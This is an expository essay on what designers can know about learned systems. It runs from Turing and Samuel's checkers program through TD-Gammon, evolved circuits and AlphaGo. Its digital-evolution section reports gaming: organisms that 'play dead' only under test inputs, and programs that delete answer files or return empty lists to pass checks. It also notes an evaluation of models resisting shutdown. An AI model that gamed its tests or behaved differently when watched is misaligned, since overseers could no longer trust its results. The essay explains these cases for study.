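# Predicting and auditing unanticipated behaviour of learned policies

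## What a designer can claim to know about a learned system

Machine learning is a way of making computer programs without writing down the rules they follow. An engineer supplies examples, or a task to practise on, and a way of scoring the results, and an automatic procedure adjusts the program until it scores well. Image classifiers, game-playing programs, chatbots and many robot controllers are made this way. Sometimes the procedure finds ways of scoring well that the engineer never imagined, and some of those are unwelcome. The engineer then has to work out how much anyone can know about the program's behaviour.

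### Objective, policy and training

Suppose a robot's job is to clear a warehouse aisle each night so that forklifts can pass in the morning. It has a camera, a distance sensor, wheels and a gripping arm. Its *policy* is the rule that maps each situation it meets to an action, or to probabilities over actions. A programmer could write the policy by hand, with rules such as "if anything is closer than half a metre, stop" and "if a box lies ahead, grip it and carry it out".

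To train a policy instead, the designer first chooses an *objective*, the score, reward or loss that training pushes the system to improve. For the robot, this might be one point for every box that crosses a painted line at the end of the aisle, minus a hundredth of a point for every second spent. The designer then chooses the architecture, which is the size and wiring of the neural network that will hold the policy. The designer also fixes the *training distribution*, which is the range of situations the system trains on and how often each occurs. This could be ten thousand simulated nights with three sizes of box, a dry floor and the lights on.

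From there the work is automatic. The robot tries actions, partly at random. The training algorithm makes actions that led to points more likely and the others less likely, and it does so by changing the network's weights, the numbers that set how strongly one unit of the network affects another. After a very large number of small changes the designer freezes the weights, and the frozen network is the policy. (Where the designer has correct answers to hand, as with labelled photographs, the objective can simply count errors. The division of labour is the same.)

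The designer chose the reward, the tasks the robot practises on and the network's architecture. Training then set the weights, which determine what the robot does with a burst box on a wet floor, so nobody chose that behaviour directly. The objective may also be a poor match for what the designer wants. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, gives the example that training may optimise a language model to predict the next word, while the developer wants a product that gives accurate and helpful information, and these two aims only partly align.

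In a handwritten program, an engineer can find the rule that stops a robot, change half a metre to a metre and know what has changed. A trained network has no such line to edit. Whatever makes the robot stop, if anything does, may be spread over thousands of weights that also affect other behaviour. The designer can read every weight and compute the network's output for any input, but lacks a short, reliable description of the network's behaviour that also covers untried inputs. Training does not supply one. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) states that the learning process does not formally guarantee correct behaviour, however well the network performs.

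### Turing's teacher

The mathematician Alan Turing described this situation long before today's learned systems existed. In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", his paper on whether machines can think, Turing (1950) wrote that the teacher of a learning machine "will often be very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", but may still be able "to some extent" to predict its behaviour. He contrasted this with ordinary computing, where the user wants a clear mental picture of the machine's state at every moment.

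Two other remarks in the same section help explain this ignorance. Turing described learning as a search for a form of behaviour that satisfies the teacher, and he thought there were probably very many such forms, so a satisfied teacher still does not know which one the pupil has found. He also noted that a teacher who communicates only through rewards and punishments conveys roughly no more information than the number of them given. A thousand yes-or-no signals carry at most a thousand bits, which is very little for specifying a response to every possible arrangement of boxes. Modern training is not strictly bound by that limit, because a labelled example or a graded score conveys more than a yes or a no, but there are still probably very many satisfactory solutions.

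### Four claims about one robot

"Behaviour" can mean several things, and the teacher's partial foresight could concern any of them. Suppose training is over, the robot scores well, and the warehouse manager asks the designer what it will do tonight.

The designer might answer by predicting the next action, for example that the robot will turn right at the second rack when there is a crate on its left. The best way to check this is to run a copy of the policy on the same camera image and sensor readings. If the policy always returns the same action for the same input, and the designer knows the exact input, this test shows what the robot will do. Usually the designer doesn't know the exact input, because the image depends on the lighting, where the robot has stopped and everything it did earlier in the night. The designer must then rely on similar past cases. A single left turn refutes the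 prediction, unless the policy returns probabilities and the designer claims only that the robot will turn right nine times in ten.

A designer can instead claim a rate, such as that the robot drops a box on fewer than one trip in a thousand. The evidence for this is a count of drops over many trips, sampled from the conditions the claim covers. One drop is not enough to refute the claim, which fails only if drops are too frequent to be explained by chance. A record with no drops is weaker evidence than people tend to assume, because if the true rate were exactly one in a thousand, a thousand independent trips would still pass without a drop about 37% of the time.

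A rate also applies only to the conditions under which it was measured, so a rate from a dry floor may be useless on a wet one. The extent to which a finding carries over to other settings is usually called *external validity*, and it is one of the tests that *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) applies to published evaluations. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an evaluation in which the developers put AI models through constructed scenarios, some of which offered a chance to resist being shut down. They counted the share of runs that a judging model graded 7 or higher out of 10 for misconduct, and they add that these figures do not establish that a model would act this way in deployment.

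An average can also hide a pattern in when a system fails. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes six hypothetical self-driving systems with the same expected performance of 62.5%, so a manager given only that figure couldn't tell them apart. One system's performance depends almost entirely on how winding the road is, and another's on fog, so a passenger could use a simple formula to decide when not to travel. For two of the others, only a complicated formula could predict success and failure, if there is any pattern at all.

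The designer could also promise that the aisle will be clear by six in the morning. This claim covers only the result, not the order in which the robot moves the boxes or the path it takes. It is supported by a record of the robot clearing the aisle from many different starting arrangements, including ones that forced it to take different routes, and by some reason to think that tonight's arrangement is not far outside them. A box in the aisle at six would refute it. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, by Bostrom and Yudkowsky, draws this distinction between a system's local behaviour and its distant consequences, using the chess computer Deep Blue as an example.

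The last claim is about the robot's aim, that it is trying to make the aisle passable. "Trying" can mean that across varied situations, including new ones, the robot takes actions that make the aisle passable, and switches to other actions when the usual ones stop working. It need not imply thoughts or wishes. But other aims fit the same record. The robot may be trying to get boxes over the painted line, which is what earned points, or out of the camera's view. In training, a box over the line was also out of the aisle and out of view, so ten thousand successful nights are equally good evidence for all three aims.

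Thousands of ordinary nights could not tell the two aims apart, so the designer needs a case in which they recommend different actions. Suppose the designer places a box where the distance sensor registers it and the camera does not. The designer starts with even odds between "passable aisle" and "clear view", and estimates that a robot with the first aim would fetch the box nine times in ten and a robot with the second only one time in ten. If the robot leaves the box where it is, the odds move to nine to one for "clear view". *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) applies similar reasoning to language models. It uses inverse reinforcement learning, which reconstructs the objectives that could explain observed behaviour, and it keeps a distribution over candidate objectives that narrows with further rounds of evidence.

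The nine-to-one figure depends on having listed the right candidates. The robot may have left the box because training never taught it to use the distance sensor, in which case the test measured its perception and gave little evidence about its aim. That would be a failure of what *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control* calls construct validity, which is whether an evaluation measures what it is supposed to measure. Likewise, a single failure does not refute a claim about aims, because the gripper may have slipped. Competent work towards something else is much stronger evidence against "passable aisle" as the aim, for example if the robot carefully carries boxes from a neighbouring aisle across the line while its own aisle stays blocked.

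### Predicting, certifying and auditing

People who work on these questions do three different jobs, which are easiest to tell apart by the claims they lead to.

*Predicting* means stating an action, a rate or a result in advance. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* argues for predicting outcomes such as success or safety, since forecasting every step is often impractical and sometimes unwanted, because a user who could write out the whole answer would have little need for the system. It proposes a second model that takes in features of the case and estimates the chance of a good outcome. For the warehouse, it might take in the wetness of the floor and the number of boxes and return a 60% chance of a clear aisle, and the manager could then send a person instead. The owner can check such a predictor against what happens, and it can be accurate even if the owner understands nothing about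 the robot's weights.

*Certifying* means proving that a stated property holds for every input in a stated range. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give the standard form. Let f be the function that the network computes, X the set of admissible inputs and ψ the property required of the output. The claim is then

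for all x in X, ψ(f(x)) holds.

A proof shows that the output satisfies ψ for every x in X, whereas a test checks only one x. A single x in X whose output violates ψ refutes the claim. In a long-standing benchmark, a network takes five measurements of another plane's position and motion and outputs advice on avoiding a collision. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes one of the benchmark's properties, which is that the network never outputs "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching.

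For the robot, the equivalent claim would be that the policy sets the wheel speed to zero whenever the distance sensor reads less than half a metre. This claim describes the policy's actions over a whole region of inputs, but those inputs are sensor readings. If the sensor fails to detect a sheet of glass, the robot can drive into it even though the certified claim still holds.

According to the *International AI Safety Report*, developers of general-purpose AI models cannot always predict which behaviours will emerge when they train a new model, and they cannot give robust, quantifiable assurances that a system will avoid specific harmful behaviours.

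*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) defines alignment *auditing* as the investigation of AI systems for hidden or unintended behaviours. The auditor may start with no stated property to check and no particular case to forecast, and has to find out which questions are worth asking. With the robot, that could mean stacking boxes in odd places, moving the painted line, switching off the lights, or looking at the network's internal activity while it works. The result is a claim about what the policy itself tends to do or aims at.

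An auditor who finds a behaviour can reproduce it for others to check, but how much an auditor learns from finding nothing depends on what the search was capable of revealing, which has to be estimated separately. "Audit" also has a wider, organisational sense. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses it to mean that outside experts with access to non-public information evaluate a developer's systems and practices and verify its safety claims. Such an audit can include an investigation of a single trained model.

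### Knowing one thing without another

These claims are more independent than they may seem. The manager can be right to expect a clear aisle at six and have no idea which box will go first. The stopping property can hold for every sensor reading while the aisle stays blocked all night, since a robot that never moves satisfies it. The designer may know the aim but be unsure of the result, as with a robot that reliably heads for the boxes but has a gripper too weak to lift the heavy ones.

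An auditor can also predict every move correctly on ordinary nights and still be wrong about the robot's aim, because different aims can lead to the same moves on those nights. Suppose she moves the painted line to the middle of the aisle and finds that the robot now drops its boxes just beyond it, in the forklifts' way. She still cannot predict which box the robot will pick up at two in the morning, but she can warn the manager to be careful where he paints the line.

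## Early learning programs that surprised their makers

By 1955, five years after Turing published his remarks on the teacher's ignorance, Arthur Samuel had a program that learned to play checkers (draughts). Samuel was an engineer at IBM who worked on machine learning in his spare time. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), he reported that such a program plays better than the person who wrote it. He also described what went badly, and gave enough detail to show which decisions he made himself and which he left to the learning procedure.

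### How the checkers program learned

A game of checkers has something like 10⁴⁰ choices of move, far too many to search. The program therefore looked a few moves ahead, usually at least three, and scored each position it reached. It then worked backwards, assuming that it would choose the highest score on its own turns and that the opponent would choose the lowest. Suppose move A allows replies worth +7 and −3 to the program, and move B allows replies worth +3 and +2. A good opponent would answer A with the reply worth −3, so the program plays B. When captures were pending, it looked further ahead, up to twenty moves, because a score taken halfway through an exchange of pieces is misleading.

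The score was a weighted sum of features of the board:

score = P + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₁₆f₁₆

P is the advantage in pieces, with kings counting for more than ordinary men. Each f measures one side's positional advantage in some respect, such as mobility or control of the centre, and each w is the weight on that feature. Samuel listed 38 features, and the program used 16 at a time. The program had to learn the right weights through play, including their signs, which determine whether each feature counts for or against a position.

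It did this mostly by playing against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Beta kept the same weights for a whole game, while Alpha revised its weights after each move. Alpha saved the score of its current position and, one move later, compared it with the new score from its look-ahead. Samuel called the difference delta. The later score was more trustworthy because it was based on positions further into the game. If a position had scored +4 and the look-ahead now gave +9, delta was +5, so the first score had probably been too low and the features that had counted in Alpha's favour needed more weight.

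The program tracked how often the sign of each feature's contribution agreed with the sign of delta. The feature with the strongest correlation received the largest weight, and the others received weights reduced by powers of two, so that a feature with a third of the top correlation got an eighth of the top weight. The program moved features that repeatedly ranked last to the bottom of a reserve list and replaced them with others. When Alpha won a game, Beta copied its weights. After Alpha lost three games, the program set Alpha's leading weight to zero as a crude way to get it unstuck.

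Samuel kept P fixed during learning. He noted that if its sign were reversed, the program would play "give-away" checkers, where the aim is to lose one's pieces, and learning would only make it better at losing them. He regarded the sign of P as one of the instructions that defined the task. In a footnote, he gave another reason for fixing it. The learning rule favoured agreement between earlier and later scores, so a program could satisfy it perfectly by using the number of squares on the board as its score, since that number never changes. Samuel found this flaw by reasoning alone, and fixing P ruled it out.

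The first series of 28 games was erratic. At least 20 different features held the largest weight at some point, and Samuel called the play in the first seven games extremely poor. By the end of the series, people were describing the program as a better-than-average player. Samuel then slowed the replacement of features, among other changes, and in a second series Alpha won 18 games against Beta, lost 4 and drew 6. The program's openings were weak and it never learned to play in a conventional manner, but its middle game was good. After 28 games it still couldn't win with two kings against one in a particular corner of the board. A separate version, which memorised some 53,000 positions instead of adjusting weights, played good openings and a poor middle game. It is hard to see how anyone could have predicted either version's strengths and weaknesses from its code.

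Samuel's main claim was that a computer could learn, in 8 or 10 hours of machine playing time, to play checkers better than the person who wrote its program. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, gave the figure as 10 to 20 hours in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), but he cited no source, so Samuel's own figure is the better one to use. The difference matters less than how modest the achievement was. The program had only to outplay one amateur, whose strength at checkers Samuel did not report.

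### One win against Robert Nealey

In 1962 Arthur Samuel's checkers program beat Robert Nealey, whom IBM's *Research News* described as a former Connecticut champion and one of the country's foremost players. The press treated the game as a computer's victory over a master. Jonathan Schaeffer, who later built Chinook, a far stronger checkers program, analysed the game in his book *One Jump Ahead* (1997), and the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* reprints his analysis.

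Nealey won the state title in 1966, so he was not a former champion when he played Samuel's checkers program in 1962. Schaeffer found no tournament results to support Nealey's reputation as a master. Chinook's analysis rated the game even until Nealey's sixteenth move, when he moved his last man off the back row and let Samuel's program get a king without giving up anything in return. Nine moves later the program made a mistake that would have let Nealey draw, but he missed the chance.

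Nealey and the program played a six-game rematch by post that took more than five months. Nealey won one game and drew the other five. In 1966 the program played four games each against Walter Hellman and Derek Oldbury, the two contestants for the world championship, and lost all eight. People still had the impression that computers had mastered checkers. Schaeffer recalls that when he asked a Canadian funding official in 1992 why his grant application had failed, the official replied that Samuel had surely solved the game thirty years before.

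A single win is poor evidence of how often the program would win, and this one depended on an opponent's mistake. The program's twenty-fifth move is more interesting because Samuel misjudged it, even though he had written the program and had all the time he wanted. In his published notes on the game, he called the move a masterstroke that made the win certain. About three decades later, analysis by another computer showed that it was a blunder.

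### The dispute in *Science*

In an article published in *Science* on 6 May 1960, Wiener disputed the view that a machine can produce only what has been put into it and must therefore always remain under human control. His main example was checkers programs that learned. He said that their tactics could be quite unforeseen, and that even the detailed weighting of their strategy showed originality.

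Wiener conceded, in a passage that people who cite the article tend to leave out, that in principle we may well be able to understand the behaviour of any machine we build "sooner or later". But he worried that a machine could finish its task before anyone understood how it was doing it, when criticism would be too late to be useful. He gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, which could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He concluded that if people cannot intervene in time, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into the machine is the one they really want.

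Samuel replied in the same journal on 16 September. He wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will. In the sentence that people remember, he insisted that "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* quotes that sentence with Wiener's name in it. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* preserves his explanation that whatever intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's own, or subsidiary ones that follow from them by rules the programmer specified.

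Much of what Wiener and Samuel said is compatible. Wiener did not deny that the program, its starting weights and everything its opponents do fully determine the machine's moves. Samuel did not assert that a person can work out those moves soon enough to act on them, and his own account of why the program beat him comes close to denying it. Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, reports Samuel's view that the program won through memory, accuracy and speed, because it did an analysis in a few seconds that would take a man years. Someone who needs years to follow an analysis can't use it to forecast a move due in half a minute. The twenty-fifth move against Nealey followed entirely from what Samuel had put in, but he could neither predict it nor assess it correctly afterwards.

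They disagreed about two things. One was the status of those "subsidiary intentions". If Samuel meant only that these intentions follow from the program, he was right, but that is not reassuring, because the unsaleable bottles also follow from the instruction to maximise production. If he meant that the programmer would recognise and accept them, his claim could be false for any particular machine. Samuel knew that a criterion could be met in ways its author would not accept, because he had closed off the square-counting trick himself.

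The other disagreement was over whether people can build a capable machine without understanding it. Samuel thought they could not, and in Burck's report he argues that instructing a machine to be intelligent takes a higher order of understanding than the machine will have, and that control will grow with that understanding. Wiener thought that automatic programming deprives the designer of an effective understanding of the machine's intermediate steps. Samuel never conceded the larger issue. In draft comments on an earlier paper by Wiener, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's later concern with the dangers of automation an "almost paranoid obsession" and judged his fears largely unjustified.

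The checkers program is a weak test of this, because Samuel had supplied so much of the thinking. He chose the features, though he admitted that some concepts checkers experts use had eluded him and that he had found some of the program's terms more or less by accident. In 1959 he also mentioned the approach of training a randomly connected network by reward and punishment, but he set it aside because the networks of the time were far too small. Somebody made that approach work on a hard game about thirty years later, also at IBM.

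### TD-Gammon's opening moves

Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon was a neural network that learned backgammon by playing against itself (*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, 1995). The network estimated how a game would end from a description of the board. After each dice roll, the program compared the positions it could legally reach and moved to the one with the best estimate. The network's weights started out random, so its first games were close to random play.

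The learning rule is a descendant of Samuel's delta. Write Yₜ for the network's estimate at turn t. After each turn the program changed the weights w by

Δw = α (Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ) Σₖ₌₁ᵗ λᵗ⁻ᵏ ∇Yₖ

The bracket is the change in the estimate from one turn to the next. If the position now looks better than it did, the earlier estimate was probably too low. The gradient ∇Yₖ shows which way to change each weight to raise the estimate made at turn k. The factor λ, between 0 and 1, makes the correction fade for turns further back, and α sets the size of the step. At the end of a game, the program used the actual result in place of the last estimate. Samuel's rule had no such step, so he needed the fixed term P. With it, a network that gave every position the same value would be wrong at the end of nearly every game and would have to change.

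Tesauro had already built a backgammon program, Neurogammon, which learned from positions where a human expert had marked the best moves. He built TD-Gammon largely to test whether learning from self-play could handle a problem of this size, and there were good theoretical reasons to doubt it. The new network received only the raw position of the pieces and no expert examples, yet it played about as well as Neurogammon. After he added some hand-made features and let it play about 1.5 million games, it lost a 40-game session to Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by one point.

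TD-Gammon's opening moves surprised expert players. When the first roll was 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1, players usually used the 1 to move a checker from the six point to the five point, where it stood alone, a move called slotting. The opponent may hit the lone checker, but if it survives, the player can cover it next turn and hold a valuable point. TD-Gammon preferred to use the 1 to move one of the two checkers furthest from home, a more cautious move called splitting.

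Experts could check this by playing out each option many times with fresh dice and comparing the average results, and by trying it in tournaments. The split did well in both, and within a few years slotting had largely gone out of fashion, although some players later took it up again for the 2-1. Here the surprise was a better solution. Similarly, Go professionals came to admire an unexpected move, the thirty-seventh, in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol in 2016.

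This case is unusually easy to interpret because the program's objective was to win, which is also what players want, and it practised under the complete rules of backgammon. Any strange move therefore had to be either strong or weak play, rather than the result of a flawed objective or an inaccurate simulation.

It also counts against Samuel's view that building requires understanding. Tesauro understood the learning rule, but he had not programmed the preference for splitting, and the network contained no explanation of it that he could look up. Experts worked out explanations afterwards by studying the positions that the move led to.

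### Thompson's tone detector

Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, gave up more control over the design. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1996) describes his attempt to produce an electronic circuit by artificial evolution. He used a chip whose logic cells can be rewired by loading a string of bits, and confined the circuit to a 10-by-10 block of cells. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at a high voltage for one and a low voltage for the other.

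He began with 50 random strings. A computer loaded each one into the real chip, played both tones several times and scored the string on the difference between the chip's average outputs for the two tones. It then recombined and randomly changed the best strings to make the next generation. After a few thousand generations, the circuit could tell the two tones apart.

An engineer would expect this to be difficult, because the cells react in billionths of a second, one cycle of the slower tone takes a thousandth of a second, and Thompson had given the circuit no clock or external timing components. To find out how it worked, he held cells at a constant value to see which of them mattered. Most did not, but fixing a few of them made the circuit perform worse even though no chain of connections led from them to the output. Thompson suggested that these cells might be acting through the power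 supply or electromagnetic coupling, effects that digital designers normally try to suppress, but he did not determine which it was.

The circuit also depended on the conditions in which it had evolved. It did worse when he loaded it into a different part of the same chip, and it was reliable only within the temperature range of about ten degrees Celsius that the chip had been exposed to during the experiment.

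This case is hard to classify. The objective was sound but limited, there was no simulator to exploit, and the circuit was remarkably small for what it did. It was a poor product, though, because a buyer would want it to work on other chips and on a hot day, and the score measured neither. The fault was in the training distribution, which contained only one corner of one chip in one laboratory. Thompson had also deliberately removed the usual constraints of digital design to see whether evolution would use the physics of the device, so he expected something of the kind, but the particular effects surprised him.

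The circuit does pose a problem for Samuel's slogan. Thompson knew every bit of the configuration and had written the scoring rule himself, but neither contained the physical interactions that the circuit relied on. Those came from the silicon, and nobody had put them in except by choosing to use a real chip.

### Digital evolution

Researchers in artificial evolution had been telling each other stories like Thompson's for years, mostly at conferences and in laboratories. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collected these stories first-hand from the people involved. In each story, a computer copies a population of programs, designs or simulated creatures with random changes, and some leave more copies than others. In engineering work, a *fitness function*, another name for the objective, determines which ones do.

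**Ofria's organisms.** Charles Ofria was studying how digital organisms cope with high mutation rates. The organisms were small programs that could copy themselves faster by performing certain tasks. To study robustness to mutation on its own, he tried to stop the copying rate from improving. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, measured how fast the mutant replicated in a separate test environment, and deleted it if it was faster than its parent.

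He expected replication rates to stay flat. They did at first, but then they began to climb, so he knew something was wrong. He eventually discovered that he had been giving the organisms the same inputs in every test. Some organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs, so they passed the test but replicated quickly everywhere else. Lehman and colleagues describe this as "playing dead". The organisms didn't have to understand that they were in a test, because the filter deleted mutants that replicated quickly on the test inputs and left the other fast mutants to multiply.

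Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the normal environment. This helped, but replication rates still rose, because the organisms now performed the tasks that sped up replication only some of the time. A mutant that performs such a task on half of its runs has an even chance of looking slow in one test, and if it passes, it then replicates faster in the population. Testing each mutant ten times would have caught most of these, since the chance of looking slow every time is about one in a thousand, but a mutant that performed the task on only one run in ten would still pass about a third of the time. Ofria finally solved the problem by dropping the separate test, tracking replication rates along each lineage in the main environment, and removing any organism that replicated faster than its ancestors.

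The simulator worked as intended in this case, but the measurement that decided which organisms survived was faulty, so the case belongs with faults in the objective. It is also the closest case to the auditor's problem, because the procedure had selected organisms for behaving well in the test environment.

**Feldt's aircraft.** In 1997 Robert Feldt was evolving software to control the brakes that stop aircraft landing on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software varies the pressure on the drums. Feldt thought the problem was hard and expected evolution to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers.

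Feldt was suspicious because the results were too good. He found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he checked the physics simulation and found that forces too large for the memory assigned to them overflowed to zero. The fitness function rewarded low stress on the aircraft and the pilot, and a force recorded as zero counted as no stress. The successful controllers were applying an enormous force, which would have been catastrophic on a real deck. Rewarding low stress was reasonable, and the fault was in the simulator. Feldt went on to develop the idea of using evolution deliberately to find bugs in software.

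GenProg evolves fixes for faulty programs, using the number of tests a candidate passes as its fitness function. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs gave it a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort. Their tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a version that passed by always returning an empty list, which has no numbers out of order.

Another experiment scored programs by how closely their output matched a correct answer stored in a text file. After several unremarkable generations, many programs got perfect scores at once. The researchers read these programs and saw that they were still plainly broken. One had deleted the answer files when it ran, and with the files missing, the test gave every program full marks.

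Both are faults in the objective and examples of what people now call specification gaming, which means scoring well on the objective as written without doing what the designer wanted. The best-known modern case is a simulated racing boat that circles to collect points without finishing its course. Repairing the objective doesn't always stop this. Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump and first scored them on the highest point their centre of gravity reached, but some grew into tall towers that stood still. He changed the measure to the height reached by whichever block had started lowest. Scores improved nearly tenfold, but when he watched the creatures, he saw tall poles with heavy heads that toppled over and swung their feet into the air.

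**Ellefsen's foragers.** Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune were studying why neural networks forget old skills when they learn new ones. Their simulated agents encountered food and poison several times over a lifetime, and were rewarded for eating food and punished for eating poison. The researchers shuffled which objects were poisonous in every generation so that the agents would have to learn to tell them apart during their lives instead of inheriting the knowledge.

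The best agents scored well at telling food from poison, apparently without perceiving either. The researchers found that their networks had almost no connections or internal neurons and used little of the sensory input. Food and poison always alternated, so a network could score perfectly by doing the opposite of whatever had last been rewarded. This strategy stopped working once the researchers randomised the order.

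The reward was right, since agents should eat food and avoid poison, although Lehman and colleagues classify this case as a misspecified fitness function. The flaw was in the training situations, which had a regularity that nobody intended, as with Thompson's chip. Unlike in the other cases, the scores and behaviour looked normal, and the problem was visible only inside the network.

### What the anecdotes are evidence of

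Lehman and colleagues asked for stories on the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes, which they call a "greatest hits" collection. The collection shows that such surprises happen to competent researchers in several different ways. It cannot show how often, because they chose each anecdote for being surprising and nobody has counted the experiments in which nothing odd occurred. They are relying on the judgement of experienced practitioners when they say that a mismatch between the intended and the actual objective is probably the most common way digital evolution surprises people.

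By contrast, the ordinary scientific record understates such results because, as the paper points out, researchers usually treat them as a nuisance, fix the bug and leave it out of the publication. Readers also underestimate how surprising a result was, because an overflow or an alternating sequence looks obvious once it has been explained. The paper warns about this hindsight bias and asks readers to give the original experimenters some leeway.

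Surprising behaviour also goes unrecorded if nobody notices it. Feldt noticed because his results were implausibly good, and Ofria because a rate changed when it should have stayed constant. The answer files were discovered because many perfect scores appeared at once. If Feldt's overflow had raised the scores by a few per cent after a plausible number of generations, he would have had much less reason to check the simulator, and the controller might have gone on to the next stage of testing with its flaw intact.

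## Predicting the result without predicting the moves

When IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, its programmers could not have predicted its next move, but they expected its moves to lead to wins and had good reasons to. Many people have since assumed that anyone who builds a system more capable than themselves will normally be in the same position. The claim that builders can't predict such a system's moves holds up fairly well, with some qualifications, but the claim that they can predict its results is much weaker than it looks. The best evidence against that second claim comes from another board game.

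### Deep Blue and AlphaGo

Bostrom and Yudkowsky explain why Deep Blue's programmers had to give up predicting its moves. Storing a reply to every position would have made the moves predictable, but chess has far too many positions. Even with unlimited storage, the programmers would have had to choose each reply themselves, and none of them could play at Kasparov's level, so the program couldn't have either. To get a stronger player, they had to let the machine work out the consequences of each move, which it did more accurately than they could. They could still predict that its moves would tend to steer the game towards positions that the rules of chess define as wins.

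Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, against perhaps two for Kasparov. It searched and scored positions much as Samuel's checkers program had done. It illustrates the argument but was not a learned policy, because engineers had built most of the scoring by hand. Hsu (1999) writes in *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips* that chess computers optimise precisely what their programmers tell them to, and that this sometimes leads to strange behaviour never seen in human play. Although his team could read the rule by which Deep Blue chose its moves, they expected unknown weaknesses to show up during a match, so they put as much chess knowledge as they could on the chip in a form that software could change.

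*Vinge's principle* is the claim that a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one. It is named after Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer who noticed that writers cannot work out what characters much cleverer than themselves would do. *Vinge's Principle*, an article on Arbital, a reference site about mathematics and AI, restricts the claim to domains too complicated for perfect play. If you could predict Deep Blue's move in every position, you could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making those moves yourself. In the resulting state of mind, called *Vingean uncertainty*, the stronger you believe the program to be, the less sure you are of its next move and the surer you are that it will win.

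AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, is the learned counterpart. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, each trying to surround more of the board, and they capture enemy stones by completely enclosing them. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes a policy network that selects moves and a value network that evaluates positions. DeepMind first trained AlphaGo on thousands of expert games and then had it play against versions of itself, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page. Through training, AlphaGo learned to evaluate positions without engineers specifying what makes a position good.

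In March 2016 AlphaGo played five games against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game went against conventional teaching and helped it win. Google put the chance of a human playing that move at 1 in 10,000, a figure that Google Arts & Culture traces to AlphaGo's own calculations. A forecaster who assumed that AlphaGo played like a person would therefore have given the move the same tiny chance. People often misread the figure as the chance that AlphaGo would play the move.

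Knowing the training recipe would not have been enough to forecast the move either. Bailey's *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* points out that training involves several sources of randomness. A second AlphaGo, trained on the same human games, might never have explored such moves in self-play, and so never learned that they were valuable.

Experts could still understand such play afterwards. *Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, 2017) describes a game in which AlphaGo placed six stones in a row along the second line from the edge, which, according to a Go proverb, leads to defeat. The stones gained only four points of territory and gave the opponent a strong position facing the centre. But they also kept the opponent's stones apart, and AlphaGo slowly wore down that position and won.

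AlphaGo's results fit the argument less well than people tend to remember. Google wrote after the match that the 4–1 score had surprised everyone, including Google. AlphaGo had beaten the European champion 5–0 the previous October, but Lee was a far stronger player. In the fourth game he played a move that Google also rated at 1 in 10,000, and he won. DeepMind knew that AlphaGo was selecting moves to win, but could not be confident that it would win until it had a record against players like Lee, which this match began.

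### RandomBlue

Someone can know the result of a game without being able to predict the moves. Suppose a weak chess player watches Deep Blue play a strong human opponent and, before each of Deep Blue's moves, has to give a probability to every legal move. In a position with 20 legal moves, the weak player can't tell which is more likely and gives each of them 5%. This forecast is uninformative but well calibrated, because exactly one of the 20 moves is played, so moves given 5% are played 5% of the time.

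Suppose Deep Blue is replaced by RandomBlue, a player that chooses each move at random using the probabilities you assign to Deep Blue's possible moves. At every turn, you make the same prediction about RandomBlue's next move as about Deep Blue's, but you expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose badly.

Strictly speaking, those beliefs are inconsistent. The probability of a whole sequence of moves is the product of the probabilities of the individual moves, each given the ones before it:

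P(m₁, m₂, …, mₙ) = p(m₁) × p(m₂ | m₁) × … × p(mₙ | m₁, …, mₙ₋₁)

The probability of a win is the sum of this product over every sequence that ends in a win. You assign the same move probabilities to both players, and they face the same human opponent, so the two sums must be equal. If you could calculate them, you would have to expect the same result from both players or change your probabilities for their moves.

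There are far too many sequences for anyone to do the sum, so the inconsistency does no harm. Suppose, for simplicity, that the game has ten critical turns, and that at each of them only one of the 20 legal moves keeps the win within reach, but you can't tell which. RandomBlue finds all ten with probability (1/20)¹⁰, about one in ten trillion. You expect Deep Blue to find them all, because you know how it chooses its moves. You believe Deep Blue will play the good move, *whichever that is*, and you have spread your probability evenly only because you can't work out which move is good.

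With enough computing power, you could work out the good move and give it a probability close to 100%. RandomBlue, drawing from your improved probabilities, would then play like Deep Blue. So your two expectations differ because your computing power is limited. More facts about Deep Blue would not remove the difference, since you could have a complete listing of its program and still give the good move only 5%.

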